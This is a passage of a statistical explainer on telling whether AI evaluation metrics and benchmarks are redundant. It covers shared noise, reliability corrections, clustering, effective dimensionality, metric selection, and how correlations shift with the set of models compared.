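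Groundedness and citation accuracy probably share some error, because the team calculates both from the same answers. If a run includes many questions that the help documents barely cover, both scores may fall. The case-level correlation gives a rough estimate of this shared error, because when two averages come from the same randomly drawn cases, their sampling errors correlate as strongly as the two metrics do across individual cases of one version. If the 0.49 correlation from the earlier yes-or-no example also applied to the pair with an observed correlation of 0.72, shared error would account for 0.49 × √(0.2 × 0.3) = 0.12 of the 0.72. Subtracting that before dividing gives a true correlation of 0.80 instead of 0.96.

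These formulas are exact for Pearson's correlation but only approximate for rank correlations, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes, because the same error can have very different effects on ranks. Two extra points on groundedness would move G from 90 to 92, ahead of H, but would leave C, at 78, between B and D.

### Shared error in online experiments

Companies that run online experiments have studied shared error closely. In these experiments, some users get a changed product while others keep the old one, and the company estimates the effect of the change on each metric. Many look for a quick metric, such as clicks, on which effects track those on a slow one, such as long-term revenue. They compare the effects on the two metrics across past experiments, so experiments take the place of versions and users that of cases.

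Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the covariance of the estimated effects on two metrics equals the covariance of the true effects plus a noise term. The noise term is proportional to the covariance of the two metrics across users, divided by the number of users per experiment. It shrinks as experiments get larger, but running more experiments of the same size only gives a more precise estimate of a covariance that still includes the noise term.

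They illustrate this with a short-term and a long-term metric from 96 comparisons at Netflix. The two metrics correlate strongly across users, which exaggerated the relation between their effects. When the researchers cut every experiment down to one million users, the slope of one effect against the other was about 50 percent steeper than with 15 million. Subtracting an estimate of the noise term removed about 63 percent of the bias in the covariance. They measured that bias against a value obtained by applying the same correction to the full experiments, so this isn't an independent test of the method.

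Shared error can also give the correlation the wrong sign. In an example from the same paper, people who click more also tend to buy more, but a clickbait headline may raise clicks while lowering purchases. In small experiments, the correlation across users could hide these opposite effects.

### Estimating reliability from repeats

To correct for independent noise, a team needs each metric's reliability, which it can estimate from repeats. It can run every version twice and correlate the eight first scores with the eight second scores. With K repeats per version, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use

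reliability of the average = 1 - MSW/MSB,

where MSW is the average variance among repeats of the same version, and MSB is K times the variance of the versions' averages. A team that correlates averages of K repeats should use the reliability of those averages, and one that correlates single runs should use the reliability of a single run.

The repeats also have to vary whatever the team regards as noise. Rerunning the same 200 questions with new random seeds shows how much the assistant's wording affects the scores, but not how much the choice of questions does.

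Reliability can also help show whether noise explains a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text in a prompt changed language models' performance on each question, and found almost no correlation between different models. Noise could have been the reason, since each estimate came from only 40 trials. But estimates from random halves of the trials had an average correlation of 0.73 on the exam MMLU-Pro, so noise could have shrunk a true correlation there by a quarter at most. A true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22, so the researchers concluded that the models really were sensitive on different questions.

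### Scoring the two metrics on different cases

Repeats alone don't remove shared error if the team still calculates both metrics from the same outputs. The team can split the 200 questions at random, calculate groundedness on one half and citation accuracy on the other, and correlate those scores across versions. It can then swap the halves, repeat this for many random splits and average the results. A lucky draw of questions in one half doesn't affect the other, so the sampling errors are independent.

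Each metric now uses only 100 questions, so its reliability falls. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to test length, a test with reliability R has reliability R/(2 - R) at half its length. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.67 and 0.54. A true correlation of 0.96 would then be observed as 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the full set, even if the metrics had never shared any error. The team should correct the split result with the half-length reliabilities before deciding that shared error explains the drop.

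Splitting questions within one run doesn't remove errors that affect the whole run, such as those from an out-of-date document index. Taking the two metrics from different repeats keeps them from sharing such errors, provided that the repeats don't have the same fault. Li and Ni did something similar with two scores for how hard a training image is. Errors in scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28, so they took the two scores from runs with different random seeds.

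With two repeats, the team can combine both ideas:

corrected correlation = √(r(X₁, Y₂) × r(X₂, Y₁)) / √(r(X₁, X₂) × r(Y₁, Y₂)).

Here X₁ is groundedness in the first repeat, Y₂ is citation accuracy in the second, and so on. The numerator compares the two metrics only across repeats, and the denominator contains their reliabilities. This is a version of a formula in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, which also uses the correlations within each repeat because it assumes independent errors.

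However, removing shared error doesn't always improve the decision. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) tested which of 69 quick metrics best tracked a slower profit metric across 262 experiments on a consumer platform. To remove shared error, Provenzano randomly split each experiment's customers in half and measured the quick metric's effect on one half and the profit metric's effect on the other. Metrics that agreed more with profit on the split data generally shared more error with it too (rank correlation 0.65). Metrics that moved with profit from customer to customer also tended to respond to the same product changes.

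Shared error therefore contained useful information about the ranking. In simulations based on the same experiments, 82 percent of metric pairs were ordered correctly when shared error was left in, compared with 73 and 64 percent for two methods that removed all of it.

Provenzano gives an example of two metrics whose true covariances with the slow metric are 1.0 and 0.8, and whose shared errors add 1.0 and 0.4. The observed covariances are therefore 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the shared errors gives the right values but narrows the gap between the metrics from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. To rank the two metrics as reliably as before, a company would need sixteen times as many experiments.

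This result is relevant to a team looking for its most similar pair of metrics. It doesn't justify leaving shared error in when the team compares a correlation with a cut-off such as 0.9, because then the size of the correlation matters. If metrics behave as in the clickbait example, shared error will also distort the ranking.

### Webber and colleagues' prediction test

Webber and colleagues also used separate sets of queries when they called precision at ten redundant because other metrics predict it at least as well as it predicts itself. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) later summarised their method. They rank search systems by one metric on a random set of queries and by the same or another metric on a second random set, then calculate Kendall's tau between the two rankings. A metric's tau with itself shows how well it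 predicts its own results, and another metric has to match or exceed that tau to make it redundant.

Average precision and nDCG were the best predictors, followed by rank-biased precision, which gives steadily less weight to lower results. Precision at ten and reciprocal rank were the worst. Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009) report in *A few good topics* that average precision even predicts precision at ten better than precision at ten itself does.

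It may seem odd that a metric can be worse at predicting itself than another metric is, but noise explains how this can happen. A metric's correlation with itself on new cases is its reliability, R₁. Its correlation with a second metric on separate cases is t × √(R₁ × R₂). The second metric is the better predictor whenever

t > √(R₁/R₂).

Suppose precision at ten had a reliability of 0.6 and average precision 0.9. If their true correlation were above 0.82, average precision would predict a system's true precision at ten better than its measured precision at ten would. Precision at ten uses only the first ten results and ignores their order, so it is plausibly noisier. In the 2010 study, differences in precision at ten were significant for 59 percent of pairs of systems, averaged over five TREC collections, compared with 68 percent for average precision and 70 percent for nDCG.

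The same pattern occurs outside search. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked survey questions by a measure of how answers varied with ideology. Rankings from two random halves of the human respondents correlated at only 0.35. The ranking from a language model trained on earlier survey data had a higher correlation with a half-sample's ranking, 0.47, because the model's predictions contained no sampling noise from that survey.

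The support team could test whether it needs citation accuracy by splitting its questions into two halves many times. For each split, it would rank the versions by citation accuracy on the second half and check whether groundedness or citation accuracy on the first half better predicted that ranking. Unlike a correlation coefficient, this test can give a different result when the two metrics are swapped. If groundedness predicted citation accuracy better than citation accuracy predicted itself, but the reverse weren't true, citation accuracy would be the easier metric to drop.

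But the result depends on the number of cases. With ten times as many queries, the reliabilities in the example would rise to 0.94 and 0.99, and average precision would need a true correlation above 0.97 to be the better predictor. A metric can therefore be redundant on a small test set and useful on a large one. Passing the test shows only that another metric predicts better with the data available. Two metrics with a true correlation of 0.85 could pass and still rank some systems differently for reasons other than noise. The test also uses the same systems on both sides, so it can't show whether the result applies to new systems.

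### When the correction fails

Spearman's correction divides by reliabilities that are themselves estimates, so if one estimate is near zero, the corrected correlation can be very large. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

Li and Ni found a more extreme case in real data when they correlated their two difficulty scores within each of 100 classes of images, with about 500 images per class and two training runs. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below -1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that, under broad conditions, the correction's average squared error is infinite even with separate runs for the correlation and the reliabilities, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close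 to zero.

Some researchers cut off corrected correlations that fall outside the possible range at 1 or -1, as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does. This is risky for a redundancy check because a failed correction then looks like perfect agreement. Li and Ni instead correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and they divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 500 units, this more than halved the squared error compared with no correction. A team with eight versions has far less data, and its corrected value could easily be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

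Reliability depends on how much the systems differ as well as on noise, so an estimate from one set of systems may not hold for another. Suppose repeated runs of each version of the support assistant have a standard deviation of 2 points on groundedness, which is a variance of 4. The scores of all eight versions have a variance of 54.9, so the reliability is 1 - 4/54.9 = 0.93. For D to H, the noise is the same but the versions are more alike, so the reliability falls to 0.79. F, G and H score 88, 90 and 91, with a variance of 2.3. This is less than noise alone would normally produce, so the estimated reliability is negative.

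Zhu shows how much this can matter for AI models that grade other models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-point checklists and made errors on 4.7 percent of the checklist items. KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the items rank the answers, was 0.522 for the model's grades and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Psychometricians have long known that reliability coefficients are lower when test-takers are similar. A team that borrows a published value for its grader could therefore make a badly wrong correction if its own answers are more or less varied in quality.

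For the same reason, no fixed number of runs is enough for every comparison. Żatuchin counted the brands a model recommended and found that five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (interval 0 to 0.52) across five wordings of one question. The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations because they came from synthetic data.

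The revised paper recommends a small pilot instead. To reach a reliability of 0.8, the number of runs per version should be four times the noise variance divided by the variance of the true scores. For groundedness across A to H, this is less than one, so one run of each version is enough. The pilot gives no usable number for F, G and H because their scores differ by less than the noise.

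## How is overlap found among many metrics at once?

Among 12 metrics there are 66 pairwise correlations, and among 135 there are 9,045. A table that long is hard to read, and looking only for pairs above 0.9 can miss overlap. Suppose the support team adds a quality score that is the sum of two unrelated metrics with equal spread. The score correlates with each metric at only 0.71, so neither pair is a redundancy candidate, even though the score can be calculated exactly from the two metrics. Pairwise correlations also don't make clear which metrics belong in a group. If one metric correlates at 0.9 with a second, and the second at 0.9 with a third, the first and third could correlate as low as 0.62.

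Four tools summarise the whole table:

| Tool | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | A distance between every two metrics, usually 1 minus their correlation | Groups of similar metrics |
| Principal components | The scores or the correlation table | Weighted sums of the metrics, with the share of variation along each |
| Effective dimensionality | The sizes of the components | One number between 1 and the number of metrics |
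| Prediction from the rest | The scores on all metrics | For each metric, how well the others predict it |

### Clustering

Suppose the team also measures politeness and speed for versions A to H, and the later versions run on larger, slower models. The Spearman correlations are:

| | Citation accuracy | Politeness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.93 | 0.21 | -0.95 |
| Citation accuracy | | 0.29 | -0.98 |
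| Politeness | | | -0.36 |

The team first subtracts each correlation from 1 to get a distance, which is 0.07 for groundedness and citation accuracy. It merges the two closest metrics into a group, then keeps merging the closest pair of metrics or groups until only one group is left. With average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members. Groundedness and citation accuracy merge at 0.07, politeness joins them at 0.75, and speed joins last at 1.76. If the team stops merging at a distance of 0.1, it has three groups, with politeness and speed each on their own.

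Some researchers subtract the absolute correlation from 1 instead, which ignores minus signs. Citation accuracy and speed are then the closest pair, at 0.02, and groundedness joins them at 0.06. Stopping at 0.1 leaves two groups, one of which combines speed with two metrics that rank the versions in almost exactly the reverse order. The order by speed can nearly be reconstructed from the order by citation accuracy, so the metrics do overlap, but a team that kept only citation accuracy from that group would favour its slowest versions.

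Absolute correlations help if the team hasn't yet reversed columns such as error rate. Once those columns are reversed, a strong negative correlation is a trade-off, and the signed distance keeps the two metrics apart. *BenchScope* clusters with absolute correlations but advises benchmark maintainers to keep strongly negative pairs because they complement each other.

The paper used this method on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which has 20 categories of tests for how well models call software functions. Across 109 models, average linkage reduced the 20 categories to seven groups. One group contained simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, whose correlations reached 0.84. The paper flags a pair as redundant at 0.9, so stopping the grouping at that level would have left more than seven groups.

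Search researchers had already clustered a much larger set, the measures in the standard TREC scoring software. *Analyses statistiques pour l'évaluation des systèmes de recherche d'information* (Déjean and Mothe, 2015) describes the study and lists the number of measures as 135, while Kutlu and colleagues give 130. The data were 23,518 pairs of a search system and a query, from seven years of TREC. The researchers used Ward's method, which at each step merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups, and then k-means, which moves each measure to the group with the nearest centre.

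Déjean and Mothe got seven groups of measures. One held uninformative measures, such as the number of documents a system returned. The largest had 45 measures, including mean average precision. Most of the other groups separated precision from recall and short result lists from long ones. They labelled one group of 18 measures "Rappel (???)", *rappel* being French for recall, so they were unsure what those measures had in common. Each data point is one system on one query, so these are case-level groups, and the measures might group differently at run level.

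### Principal components and effective dimensionality

Clustering puts each metric in exactly one group, while principal component analysis finds weighted sums of metrics. The first component is the weighted sum on which the systems differ most, and each later component is the one on which they differ most after the earlier ones are removed. If the team rescales every metric to a variance of 1, the variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the correlation table and add up to the number of metrics.

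Two metrics that correlate at 0.9 have eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The first component is in effect their average and has 95 percent of the variance, while the second is the difference between them. Effective dimensionality turns these eigenvalues into a single number:

effective dimensionality = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues).

For this pair it is 2²/(1.9² + 0.1²) = 4/3.62 = 1.10. It would be 2 for two unrelated metrics and 1 for two identical ones.

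The team can skip the eigenvalues, because their squares add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the correlation table. With k metrics whose squared correlations average m,

effective dimensionality = k/(1 + (k - 1) × m).

The squared correlations among the team's four metrics average 0.50, so the effective dimensionality is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.50) = 1.6. Squaring removes the minus signs, so the trade-off with speed also counts as overlap.

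*BenchScope* calculated an effective dimensionality of 1.66 for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, using scores from 4,576 models. The value was low partly because BBH and MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, got 1.78 for the same leaderboard and number of models. The results may differ because Wang used correlations, while *BenchScope* didn't rescale the scores, which gave more weight to benchmarks with a wider spread. Wang also got 7.12 for 49 leading models on a more varied set of 31 benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, writing and work as an agent.

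A low effective dimensionality doesn't always mean that a suite covers little. Two unrelated metrics have an effective dimensionality of 2, but adding an exact copy of one lowers it to 1.8, even though no information is lost. *BenchScope* reports that adding one more part of the MATH benchmark lowered a suite's effective dimensionality by 28 percent, while adding a part of BBH raised it by 24 percent. The result therefore depends on what a team counts as a separate metric. *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (D'Agostino, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in its averages by giving a combined weight of one to all versions of a metric that differ only in time resolution.

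Having few systems also lowers the value, because unrelated metrics then correlate by chance. For T unrelated metrics and N systems, *BenchScope* gives an expected value of about TN/(T + N). Twelve unrelated metrics scored on the team's eight versions would give about 4.8, so the team might mistake them for fewer than five distinct metrics. For six scores and 4,576 models the formula gives 5.99, so a shortage of models can't explain the leaderboard's 1.66.

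Independent noise and pass-or-fail scoring have the opposite effect because they weaken correlations. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models, but only eight components were larger than expected from randomly shuffled results. Researchers also split the models into random halves 50 times and compared the components from each half. The first component matched well (a correlation of 0.86) and the second fairly well (0.69), but the correlation was below 0.5 from the third onward.

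The paper concludes that BigCodeBench has eight or nine statistically significant dimensions, of which two or three are reproducible. It treats effective dimensionality as an upper bound. In simulations with a known number of abilities, effective dimensionality was 1.5 to 8 times the true number, but it usually ranked the simulated benchmarks correctly. It is therefore better for comparing suites of similar size, scored on similar models, than for counting abilities.

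Horn's parallel analysis estimates how many components to keep by generating random tables of the same size as the data and keeping only the components whose eigenvalues exceed, for example, 95 percent of the random ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied it to the scores of 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Only the first component met the threshold, and it explained 95.25 percent of the variance.

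That result may not show that the tasks rank models alike. The paper describes a 23 × 10 table and standardises its columns. If the columns are the 10 models, a dominant component mostly means that the models do poorly on the same tasks, which could be true even if every task ranked the models differently. To test whether tasks rank models alike, researchers need to subtract each task's average across models first, as *BenchScope* does. For BigCodeBench, subtracting each model's average instead cut the effective dimensionality from 28.9 to 4.4, and subtracting both averages raised it to 62.3.

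### Predicting each metric from the others

The remaining tool tests directly whether a team could do without a metric. Navasardyan and Davtyan used it in their audit of benchmarks for physical reasoning. From a list of 152 models and 51 benchmarks, they chose the 51 models and 12 benchmarks with enough published scores, and ran 159 of the missing evaluations themselves. The average Spearman correlation between benchmarks was 0.49. Only two pairs were above 0.8, and the authors call these substitutes:

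- EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask about relations in a single image, at 0.876 (interval 0.78 to 0.93);
- Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, the two pointing benchmarks, at 0.860 (0.73 to 0.93).

They then predicted each benchmark from the other 11 with ridge regression, which fits a linear formula but keeps its weights small to limit overfitting. They left out one model at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing model's score. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. R² ranged from 0.32 for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, to 0.73 for Where2Place.

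These R² values don't simply follow the pairwise correlations. ERQA, a test of reasoning about a robot's surroundings, had no substitute, but its R² was 0.71. EmbSpatial had the closest substitute, with a correlation of 0.876, but its R² was 0.46. If the relationship were linear, that substitute alone would give an R² of about 0.77. The regression predicts scores instead of ranks, and it fits 11 weights using about 50 models, so the extra benchmarks may worsen its predictions for a new model. An R² of 0.46 therefore isn't good evidence that half of EmbSpatial is unique.

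A low R² can mean that a benchmark measures something the others don't, or that its scores are noisy, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge. The number of questions in a benchmark can partly show which is true. RealWorldQA has 765 questions and models average 68 percent, so the luck of which questions it contains should cause only about 4 percent of the variance between models. For the next two least predictable benchmarks, RoboSpatial and BLINK, the figures are about 8 percent and less than 1 percent. Noise from the choice of questions therefore can't explain why the three are so hard to predict. However, the scores come from many reports, which may have used different prompts and rules for reading answers. Navasardyan and Davtyan note that only repeated evaluations that vary these settings could separate noise from unique content.

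A metric can also correlate weakly with others because it is flawed. *SUPERVISE* (2026) compared metrics for methods that divide an image into small patches of similar pixels. Three of the metrics measure how uniform the colour is within each patch, but one of them, ICV, correlated only weakly with the other two. According to the paper, this is probably because ICV is sensitive to scale and lighting, which would be a reason to drop it.

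High overlap is also ambiguous. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measure a benchmark's redundancy as its average rank correlation with all the others in its field. They also use this score to find "anchor" benchmarks that can represent the rest, so the most redundant benchmark may be the best one to keep if a team can run only one.

### Why clusters and components give different counts

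In the physical-reasoning audit, stopping the clustering at a correlation of 0.8 would leave the two pairs and eight single benchmarks, for ten groups in total. But the first principal component accounts for 55.2 percent of the variance, so the effective dimensionality is at most 3.1, however the remaining variance is divided.

A simpler case, with 12 metrics in which every pair correlates at 0.5, shows how both can be right. Clustering with a strict stopping point leaves 12 groups, because no two metrics are near-duplicates. Yet the first eigenvalue is 6.5, or 54 percent of the total, and the effective dimensionality is 3.2. The first component captures the moderate overlap that all 12 metrics share, which is not obvious from any single pair.

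Three of these metrics could not replace the other nine. A linear formula using all 11 other metrics could explain only 46 percent of the variance in any one of them, close to the audit's median R² of 0.47. The components are also mixtures of metrics, so a team would have to run all 12 metrics to calculate a system's score on the first component.

Groups can also outnumber components because several groups can sit at different positions along the same components. In the search study, Déjean and Mothe plotted the measures on the first two components. One axis ran from recall to precision and the other from short to long result lists, and the groups occupied different parts of the plot.

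Methods for counting components also give different results. On 1,000 individual items from the function-calling leaderboard, *BenchScope* found an effective dimensionality of 1.5. Parallel analysis gave three components, and the Kaiser rule, which counts eigenvalues above 1, gave eight. A count of how many things a suite measures therefore means little without the method and the level of detail.

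### Choosing a smaller set

After clustering, a team can keep one metric from each group. Déjean and Mothe chose the measure nearest the centre of each group except the uninformative one, which gave them six measures. To check the choice, they ranked search systems by their average on all 135 measures and by their average on the six. The two rankings were broadly similar for the three queries they show.

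Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025), in *Metric Design != Metric Behavior*, turned this approach into a workflow for metrics of dimensionality reduction, which means drawing data with many variables as a flat map. For each of 96 datasets, they made 300 maps using 40 techniques with random settings, and ranked the maps by every metric. They calculated Spearman correlations between the metrics within each dataset and averaged them across datasets. They then grouped the metrics into five clusters by average linkage, using 1 minus the average correlation as the distance, and kept the metric in each cluster that had the highest average correlation with the others. The clusters often mixed metrics designed for different purposes.

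To test the workflow, Bae and colleagues drew 200 sets of metrics at random, 200 balanced by the metrics' intended purposes, and 200 with one metric from each cluster. They then checked how similarly the sets of each kind ranked the maps. With five to ten metrics, the sets drawn from clusters agreed most, but with four there was no significant difference. Picking one metric per cluster can therefore make a ranking depend less on which metrics researchers choose. That doesn't necessarily make the ranking better, since a researcher who always used the same single metric would get perfectly stable rankings. Bae and colleagues also removed any metric that formed a cluster by itself, treating it as an outlier that could add noise, though this could discard the metrics with the most unique information.

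Greedy selection doesn't need clusters. It starts with the best single metric and keeps adding whichever one contributes most to those already chosen. Navasardyan and Davtyan define the contribution of a benchmark as

utility = g × (1 - R²),

where R² is how well the benchmarks already chosen predict the new one, and g is its Gini coefficient, which is half the average gap between two models' scores divided by the average score. RefSpatial-Bench came first with 0.343. Where2Place had the second-highest Gini coefficient, 0.265, but its substitute was already in the set. By the time it entered, in fifth place, its R² was 0.78 and its utility only 0.058.

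The first four benchmarks selected (RefSpatial-Bench, MindCube, VSI-Bench and BLINK) accounted for 78.5 percent of the total utility of all 12. Forcing the selection to start with either BLINK or VSI-Bench produced the same four. Starting with Where2Place, RoboSpatial or SAT (a test about changing scenes) kept three of the four and lowered the utility to between 69 and 75 percent.

The 78.5 percent is a share of this particular utility, not of the information in the suite, and the authors say they haven't tested other definitions of g. For the same gaps between models, the Gini coefficient is higher when scores are lower, so it depends on whether a team records accuracy or error rates. RefSpatial-Bench has an average accuracy of 29.9 percent. Recording error rates instead would have lowered its coefficient from 0.34 to 0.15 and raised SAT's from 0.10 to 0.21, making SAT the first pick.

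The later steps also make the remaining benchmarks look more redundant than they are. CV-Bench came last, with an R² of 0.90, but by then the formula had 11 predictors and was fitted to only the 27 models with complete scores. Eleven unrelated predictors would have reached an R² of about 0.42 by chance. CV-Bench's R² was 0.61 on models that weren't used to fit the formula.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set of a given size. In Wang's measure of coverage, each new benchmark adds less as the set grows, so greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage for that size. Seven of 12 language benchmarks were enough for 90 percent coverage.

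Any rule that favors metrics that the others can't predict can also favor noise. If the support team added a metric that gave each version a random score, the other metrics couldn't predict it, and with enough spread in its scores, it would be among the first the rule selected. Checking each metric's reliability with repeats before selection would exclude it.

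## Does the correlation hold for other models, and after training on one of the metrics?

The support team calculated its rho of 0.93 across versions A to H. Without the three oldest versions, rho falls to 0.80, and across F, G and H alone it is 0.50. The correlation depends on which systems are compared, so it isn't a fixed property of the two metrics.

Much of the difference comes from the general-ability factor, the variation that metrics share because stronger models tend to do better on almost everything. Suppose each of two metrics adds general ability to a skill that only it measures, and the two skills are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 across the systems, the metrics correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among close competitors, whose general ability has a variance of only 1, they correlate at 0.5. So two metrics that share only general ability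 can still become a redundancy candidate if the systems range widely enough in ability.

A single weak version can raise a correlation. If two metrics have a rho of 0 across seven versions, adding an eighth that comes last on both raises rho to 0.33.

The general-ability factor is strong in current models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared academic benchmarks with benchmarks of economically useful work and found that every pair correlated positively, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. But in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with an estimate of overall capability, because the models tested on it all had similar ability.

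Zhang and colleagues compared strong and weak models on MMBench, a benchmark with separate sub-tests for skills such as reading text in images and recognising celebrities. Most pairs of sub-tests correlated above 0.6 among the 50 models with the lowest overall scores, while correlations were clearly lower among the 50 with the highest. They explain that weak models lack basic abilities, and that improving these raises many scores at once, whereas strong models already have them and differ on harder tasks. They therefore advise against including uniformly poor models in a redundancy analysis.

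The bottom 50 may also have had a wider range of ability, which would raise their correlations even without this effect. In a related test on 18 benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues needed more questions to rank the top 50 accurately than to rank the bottom 50, as one would expect if the top models' scores were closer together.

Overlap doesn't always fall steadily as models get stronger, though. *BenchScope* sorted the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and calculated the effective dimensionality of the six benchmarks for 500 models at a time. The dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle of the leaderboard, where the benchmarks overlapped most, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The paper suggests that developers of the strongest models have different priorities in training, such as reasoning or following instructions. A correlation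 calculated from fairly strong models is not a reliable guide for comparing the strongest ones.

### A correlation that changed sign

*BenchScope* also contains the clearest example of a correlation that depends on which models are included. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about long texts such as murder mysteries. The Spearman correlation between MATH and MuSR scores was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but -0.64 (interval -0.71 to -0.54) across 188 models with published scores for each part of the benchmarks. Well-known models were overrepresented among these 188.

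The paper's introduction attributes the reversal to model size, but its own figures support this only in part:

| Set of models | Correlation of MATH and MuSR | After controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Curated 188 | -0.64 | -0.63 |

Size explains some of the positive correlation on the full leaderboard, since larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. It explains almost none of the negative correlation among the 188. If the two sets differed only in their mix of sizes, controlling for size should have brought the correlations close together, but they remain more than 0.9 apart. (The controlled figure for the full leaderboard uses the 3,502 models whose size the researchers could determine.)

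The results within size groups support the same conclusion. Among the 188, the correlation was -0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and -0.30 for larger ones. In the full leaderboard, it was positive in every subgroup the researchers checked, including those based on size. The paper advises anyone choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect a trade-off between the two scores, but that advice seems to apply only to models like the curated ones.

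*BenchScope* suggests that selection or training style may account for the rest. Selection alone can create a negative correlation. If models enter a collection because they are good at mathematics or long reasoning, models that are poor at both will be missing, and being better at one will seem to make a model worse at the other. A team can cause the same problem by comparing only the versions someone chose to keep.

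By contrast, BBH and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96 among the curated models too. Their lowest correlation in any leaderboard subgroup was 0.88, among models with at least 30 billion parameters. That pair remains a redundancy candidate in nearly every group, while a team could reach opposite conclusions about MATH and MuSR depending on which models it tested.

### Removing general ability

Partial correlation estimates how strongly two metrics would correlate among systems that are equal on some third variable. For metrics X and Y and a third variable Z, it is

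partial correlation = (r(X, Y) - r(X, Z) × r(Y, Z)) / √((1 - r(X, Z)²) × (1 - r(Y, Z)²)).

The numerator subtracts the correlation that Z alone would produce, and the denominator rescales the result to lie between -1 and 1. The team can compute a partial rank correlation by putting Spearman correlations into the same formula.

The support team can use speed as a rough stand-in for model size, since its larger models are slower. With the earlier correlations of -0.95 and -0.98 between speed and the two metrics, the partial correlation is

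(0.93 - 0.95 × 0.98) / √((1 - 0.95²) × (1 - 0.98²)) = -0.02.

The growth of the underlying model could therefore account for all of the 0.93. With eight versions, however, the partial correlation is very fragile, and could rise to 0.48 if two neighbouring versions swapped places in the speed ranking.

The partial correlation also depends on the choice of Z. If the team controlled for the sum of the two metrics, the partial correlation between them would be exactly -1, because among versions with the same sum, a higher score on one metric means an equally lower score on the other. Controlling for the average of a larger suite that includes both metrics has a similar but weaker effect. Controlling for a noisy measure of general ability removes too little of its influence.

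In their audit of 12 physical-reasoning benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general ability from nine benchmarks outside that suite, which covered areas such as academic knowledge, reading documents and understanding video. The first principal component of these nine had a rank correlation of 0.95 with that of the 12 physical benchmarks. They then used this outside measure to predict each physical benchmark's scores, subtracted the predictions, and correlated the residuals.

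The average correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6 out of 66. The 0.250 ignores minus signs, and since at least one remaining correlation was negative, the ordinary average was lower still. Navasardyan and Davtyan conclude that general ability accounts for roughly half of the agreement. Individual pairs behaved very differently:

| Pair of benchmarks | Original correlation | After removing general ability |
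|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ERQA and MindCube | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.00 | -0.36 |

The first two pairs, the audit's only substitutes, still agree closely after controlling for general ability. ERQA's correlation with MindCube was originally lower than its correlations with EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, but it is the only one of the three that remains. So the size of the original correlation didn't show which agreement was due to general ability. VSI-Bench and BLINK looked unrelated at first, but among models of equal general ability, those that do better on video tend to do worse on comparing images.

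Many models lacked some of the nine outside scores, so the researchers filled in the missing ones. They then repeated the analysis without filled-in scores, using only the 32 models that had at least four of the nine. The correlations for the first three pairs stayed above 0.65, but ERQA's correlations with EmbSpatial and CV-Bench fell to about zero.

Even when the partial correlation is low, either metric may be enough to rank future versions of the assistant if they also differ mainly in the strength of the underlying model. The partial correlation matters more when the team chooses between versions built on the same model, because differences in general ability can't make the two rankings agree.

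### Testing other systems and prompts

A team can also calculate the correlation separately for weak and strong systems, or for small and large ones. Grouping systems by size, release date or an outside test is safer than grouping them by the average of the metrics under study, because among systems with similar averages, those that do better on one metric tend to do worse on another, which lowers the correlation. Zhang and colleagues sorted models by overall score for their comparison, and *BenchScope* did the same for its sliding groups, so this may have affected their results too.

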